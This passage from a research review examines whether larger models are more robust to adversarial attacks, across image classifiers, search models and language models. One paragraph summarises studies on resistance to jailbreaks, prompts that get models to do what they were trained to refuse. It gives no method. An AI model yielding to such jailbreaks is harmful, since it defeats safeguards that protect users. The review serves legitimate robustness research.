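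### Images that no classifier could get right

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify each one. By their criteria, 727 of the images no longer showed a recognizable object of the original class. For 39% of these, most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class as the network. If people would correctly classify all the attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

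The three viewers were a small sample, all from the research team, and they knew what the images were for. Even so, the finding qualifies the evidence from Yang and colleagues that a perfectly robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the dataset, but an attack can make an image look like something else without turning it into another image from the dataset. Attacks seem to do this for about 7% of the test images, and making a classifier larger would not help with those.

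The 727 images account for only part of the shortfall. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

### Robust and ordinary gains from size

The largest experiments use ImageNet, usually with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on up to a billion images. To reduce the computation, they trained first on small images with weak attacks and then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. Their largest network, ViT-g, has 1,013 million parameters and reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, which had 197 million parameters. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54% and credited both generated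 images and larger models.

ViT-g had five times as many parameters as its predecessor and was trained on about a thousand times as many images, so its record doesn't show how much size contributed. Measuring that requires comparing networks of different sizes trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues report several such pairs. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) adds two for MNIST at radius 0.1, where the adversarial loss is a guaranteed upper bound. The percentages in brackets are relative reductions.

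| Change in the network | Training data | Standard loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times wider | MNIST | 2.27% to 1.32% (42%) | 6.51% to 4.79% (26%) |
| deeper | MNIST | 1.78% to 1.15% (35%) | 5.28% to 4.20% (20%) |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 27.0% to 25.2% (7%) | 47.5% to 45.3% (5%) |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 25.2% to 23.5% (7%) | 45.3% to 45.1% (0.4%) |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | plus ImageNet-21K | 22.8% to 21.0% (8%) | 41.7% to 39.5% (5%) |
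| ViT-H to ViT-g | plus DataComp-1B | 16.1% to 16.1% (0%) | 30.2% to 29.0% (4%) |

The adversarial loss falls more than the standard loss in five of the six pairs when measured in percentage points, partly because it starts much higher. The standard loss falls more in five of the six when the drop is measured as a share of the starting value. The two gains are of similar size in these experiments, whereas Bubeck and Sellke write that larger networks help robustness far more than they usually help ordinary accuracy.

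The comparison is imperfect. Both columns describe networks trained for robustness, which may need more capacity for ordinary accuracy too, because the two goals conflict. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network is already close to 100% accurate, so extra size can add almost nothing, while robust accuracy can still rise by more than 20 points. The larger networks in the table also used more computation on the same data. On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H used about three times as much as ViT-L and trained against stronger attacks in the first stage.

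The benefits of model size and data appear to depend on each other. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H improved robust accuracy by 0.2 points with ImageNet-1K alone, but by 2.2 points with a longer training run and ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images. Switching ViT-L to the larger dataset without training longer added 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data to show their advantage. This fits the formula for CIFAR-10, in which the data term dominates the loss when data is scarce, and a larger network can reduce only the other term.

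Increasing a model's size does not always make it more robust. On MNIST, doubling the width from 8 to 16 times the original raised the bound on adversarial loss from 4.79% to 5.27%. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest transformer does slightly worse than the next largest against one of AutoAttack's component attacks. For networks with guaranteed robustness, Prach and Lampert cite a large comparison in which methods that needed very different amounts of memory and computation reached similar robust accuracy.

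### Needed to represent, or only to train?

A robust network may have to be large because no small one can represent a robust classifier, or because training finds robust classifiers more easily in large networks. The CIFAR-10 formula shows that more training can make up for some reduction in size. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss by training on about 2.2 times as many images, which takes about 10% more computation.

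The exchange has a limit. If the optimal network has $N$ parameters and trains on $D$ images, the smallest network that could ever match its loss has $N_{\min}$ parameters, where

$$\frac{A}{N_{\min}^{\alpha}}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Below this size, the loss stays too high even with unlimited data. This threshold applies to wide residual networks trained in one particular way, so it is not a general lower bound on the size of a robust classifier. A better training method could lower the threshold without changing what small networks can represent.

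Pruning and distillation can distinguish between the two explanations, because they produce a small network without training it against an adversary from scratch. Suppose one adversarially trains the MNIST network with 3.3 million parameters and then prunes it to 52,000 weights. If its robust accuracy on new digits stays near 90%, then a small robust classifier exists, and the original 52,000-parameter network collapsed because training failed. A drop to 10% would be much less informative, since another choice of weights might have worked.

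If training followed by fast pruning produces a small robust network, the result would also count against Garg and colleagues' theorem as an explanation for that task, because their bound covers the combined procedure. Neither the task nor the limits of efficient computation would then require a large final model. The most likely remaining explanation would be that gradient descent works better when it has many weights to adjust.

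The law of robustness restricts a distilled student model only if the student copies its teacher's fit to noisy labels. A test of the law on distilled students therefore has to measure their training error as well as their robust accuracy.

### Size without adversarial training

Larger networks don't reliably become more robust when they train only on unperturbed images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an ImageNet experiment that varied network size by multiplying the number of filters in every layer by the same factor. Networks trained without adversarial examples were most robust at an intermediate size, while adversarially trained networks became more robust with size throughout the range tested, with some exceptions against multi-step attacks.

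The apparent benefit of size also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even after ordinary training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted such gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for an adversarial example by solving an optimization problem. Testing only weak attacks can therefore make size look more useful than it is.

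This problem affects one of the strongest claims that larger models are more robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that an attack turned into wrong ones. This rate fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but by only 3.2 for each tenfold increase in training images.

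Most of these attacks do not search for a model's weaknesses. They include random perturbations, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. None of them uses the model's gradients or keeps the change within a fixed radius. The result is therefore closer to loss under random noise than to adversarial loss, which can be far higher.

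The two slopes also do not separate the effects of size and data, because larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59 in this sample). The models differ in architecture and training method too. DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale.

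### Search engines and language models

One experiment outside vision suggests that size matters less for robustness than for ordinary performance. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied search models that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well the two lists match. The models had 0.5 million to 87 million parameters, and the training sets contained 30,000 to 480,000 query-document pairs. An adversary alters a document's text to try to raise its ranking.

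Robustness to these attacks varied irregularly with model size after ordinary training, but closely followed a power law after adversarial training. On images, too, size improves robustness most reliably in adversarially trained networks.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that robustness depends more on the amount of data, while ordinary performance depends more on the size of the model. If robustness mainly required capacity, one would expect the opposite. But they base this contrast largely on tests with unfamiliar topics and document types, which they count as robustness although no adversary is involved. They also estimate that improving both robustness and ordinary performance by 10% in a model with seven billion parameters would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. A model that large would be 2,000 times the size of any they used to fit their curves.

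*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* describes earlier findings on language models as mixed. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary, the paper found that larger models are not consistently more robust, and that at a fixed model size, attackers currently gain more from extra computation than defenders do. However, adversarial training works better on larger models, which could eventually favor the defender.

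Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on adversarial training for text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computation needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of model parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation.

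Because the computation per training example is roughly proportional to $N$, this means the larger model needs only about 40% as many examples. Larger models use data more efficiently in adversarial training, but the smaller model still reaches the same robustness with less computation. This computation can be measured only for models that reach the target, so the result doesn't show whether robustness requires a minimum size. The training recipe also varied with model size, which may have affected the exponent.

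Canale's review of other studies finds no consistent relationship between model size and resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In one experiment, models trained with human feedback became harder to jailbreak as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. In another, size made no difference within model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. A third found that larger models could be jailbroken with fewer examples of bad behavior in the prompt. The theorems about perturbation radius do not apply directly to jailbreaks, because jailbreaks are not small changes to an input that leave its correct label intact.

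### A square-root law for learning from prompts

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim a law for how robust this in-context learning is. They study simplified transformers that learn linear rules, and an adversary who can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance $\rho$. According to their bound, the shift increases the worst-case error by a term proportional to

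$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

plus a term in $\rho^2$ that shrinks with more examples. Here $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $m$ the width of an attention head, the part of a transformer that relates one piece of the prompt to another. The largest shift that a model can tolerate would then grow as $\sqrt m$.

The proof assumes the dependence on $m$ instead of deriving it. It cites a lemma about how sensitive the model's predictions are to a change in the task, but the bound in that lemma does not contain $m$. Another of its lemmas states that a perfectly trained model performs ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule, with a penalty that depends only on the noise and the spread of the tasks. Two perfectly trained models with different $m$ would then make identical predictions and be equally robust, contrary to the assumption. Zhang and colleagues checked their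 main derivations in the proof assistant Lean, but a correct derivation from this assumption cannot show that the assumption holds.

In experiments with artificial tasks, the tolerated shift grew as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to seven billion parameters by reversing some of the labels in the prompt's examples. On a task with two labels, they recorded the largest share they could reverse while a model stayed above 70% accuracy. For Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, this share rose from 44% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59% at three billion. With four examples, however, it was slightly higher at three billion parameters (60%) than at seven billion (57%).

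Shares this high suggest that the test instead measures how little the prompt affects a model's answers. If half the labels are reversed at random, the examples no longer show which label is which, and a model that learned only from them would be right about half the time. A model that stays above 70% must be relying on what it learned about the task in training.
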